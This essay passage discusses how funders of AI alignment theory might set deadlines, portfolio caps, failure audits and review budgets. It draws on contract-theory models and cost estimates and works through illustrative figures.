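Green and Taylor's contract becomes a single hard deadline if the project needs only one breakthrough, or if not even the team can tell whether it has made the first. With one breakthrough, the best deadline is

$$T=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(\frac{\lambda B-c}{\phi}\right),$$

where *φ* is what a year of misused money is worth to the team. It can't exceed *c*, the yearly cost. With a breakthrough rate of 0.15, a cost of $0.5 million and a success worth $50 million, the deadline is 17.6 years if the team values misused money as highly as the funder does. It is 33 years if the team values it at a tenth of that.

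Those dates are much later than the 8.4 years that the standard model gives for the same programme, because Green and Taylor assume that everyone knows the idea is sound and use the deadline only to keep the team honest. The standard model's formula is the same except that it replaces *φ* with *c* and multiplies by the odds that the idea is sound. So if an idea has less than an even chance of being sound, a funder worried only about the idea should set an earlier end date than one worried only about the team's honesty. Doubt about the theory is probably a stronger reason for alignment funders to set end dates than distrust of the researchers.

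Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) model a funder who doesn't know the team's ability, can't see its effort and can't see what it is learning about the project's quality. They find that the combination of these problems, rather than any one alone, generally prevents an efficient outcome. Funders of theoretical work usually face all three. A practical rule would set a soft deadline followed by probation, with the standard model's stopping date as a final limit.

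### Rules that bind the whole portfolio

A funder can also keep each programme's terms flexible but limit how many programmes it funds. For example, it could have eight places and let newcomers compete for them at each review. Compared with most rules, this better answers the objection that flexibility shields programmes from being cut, because supporters have to show that a programme is better than challengers with equally large stakes.

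The funder can tilt the contest towards existing programmes by inviting weak challengers, but even an honest contest can favour newcomers too much. If ten newcomers are equally good, and reviewers' scores have a typical error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. Newcomers also have no record of disappointments to count against them. A challenger should therefore have to win by a clear margin. If good challengers are rare, the funder has to be willing to leave a place empty, or stalled programmes will keep theirs by default.

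A required rate of turnover is cruder. Replacing one of the eight programmes each year forces the funder to end something, even if every programme has supporters. But if the funder can't tell which programme is worst and picks at random, a sound programme with a breakthrough rate of 0.15 a year succeeds before its removal only about 55% of the time, compared with 70% under a fixed eight-year term. Both rules keep a hopeless programme for eight years on average, so turnover is worth requiring only if the funder ranks programmes better than chance. A funder can also get around the rule by renaming a programme and counting it as a new one.

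Nielsen and Qiu's failure audit addresses a different fault, which is that funders call their work high-risk when few of their projects fail. In 2018 the European Research Council reported that it mostly funded high-risk work and that 79% of its projects had achieved a breakthrough or a major advance. Nielsen and Qiu don't think both can be true in any useful sense of "high-risk". They propose that independent auditors check a funder's grants, and that the programme manager lose their job if the failure rate stays below some threshold, such as 50%. In FQxI's *Risky Business*, the biologist Carl Bergstrom reports that researchers and funders blame each other for the shortage of risky work. An audit would at least stop funders from using researchers as an excuse.

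Chance makes the audit unreliable for a small portfolio. With eight grants, a manager whose projects fail 60% of the time would fall below the threshold in 17% of audits, and one whose projects fail 30% of the time would meet it in 19%. Auditors would also have to recognise failure. *The Challenges of Identifying Significant Epistemic Failure in Science* (Lehmann, Borggräfe and Gläser, 2022) describes failure as something people cherish in theory and ignore in practice.

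The audit's effect on shielding depends on how it counts unfinished programmes. If they count as failures, a manager can keep a few hopeless ones running to look bold. If only finished programmes count, a manager who never ends any has no failures to show, which is a reason to start ending some. The second version clearly discourages shielding better, but neither version shows whether the manager ended the right programmes.

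Nielsen and Qiu also suggest limiting some programme managers to five years and closing some funding organisations on a set date. A five-year limit would regularly put someone new in charge of renewals, and almost no manager would stay long enough to see how a theory turned out.

None of these rules has much evidence behind it. IFP's *Science Agencies Need Metascience Units* (2026) says the same of most ideas for improving science funding. Nintil's *Limits and Possibilities of Metascience*, a reply to Nielsen and Qiu, argues that the main obstacle is that experiments are hard to run and their results are hard to compare.

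### What reviewing costs

Reviews use money and expert time that could go to research. Walwyn (2016), in *Administration Costs in the Management of Research Funds*, estimated these costs from the records of a South African funding agency. At his exchange rate, outside evaluation of a proposal costs about $28,000, monitoring the project $21,000, and an outside assessment at the end $42,000. With internal reviews and training, the total comes to $119,000 per project.

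In Walwyn's model, more oversight makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves money for fewer projects. He concludes that projects under $100,000 don't justify expensive evaluation, and that spending more than 20% of a fund on administration is rarely worthwhile. He calls the study an initial investigation and tested the model on only one fund, which supported industrial research. But in any field, the fixed cost of a review will take a larger share of a small grant than of a large one.

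Suppose a competent review of an alignment theory costs $30,000 in experts' time. That is 2% of the budget for a three-year, $1.5 million programme, but 60% of a $50,000 grant. A programme tapered to $150,000 a year would spend 20% of its money on annual reviews, so the funder should review it once, at the end of the five years, which would take only 4% of the total.

### Where a hard criterion is still better

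Small grants should therefore usually have a hard end. The funder can pay an individual theorist for a year, promise nothing afterwards, and treat any later application as new. This takes almost no administration, and a theorist with a good result can apply again.

A hard criterion also suits a programme whose success or failure anyone can check. If a team says its method will beat random sampling on a published set of networks by a given date, a panel of experts adds little to the comparison. A hard criterion is also suitable once a team has reported a breakthrough and said what remains to be done. Green and Taylor's funder sets its short hard deadline at that point.

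The funder's own weaknesses can also be a reason to use a fixed stopping date. A foundation whose only grant officer recruited the team and knows no independent judge can't run the review that a flexible rule needs. It would do better to have someone else write a stopping date into the grant. The date can be approximate, since moving it by a couple of years made little difference in the $50 million example.

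A hard kill criterion fits worst when a team needs several years of groundwork, can name intermediate results that informed outsiders could judge, and costs enough to justify consulting them. For such a team, the funder can keep a hard limit on total time and use reviews to decide what happens before that limit.
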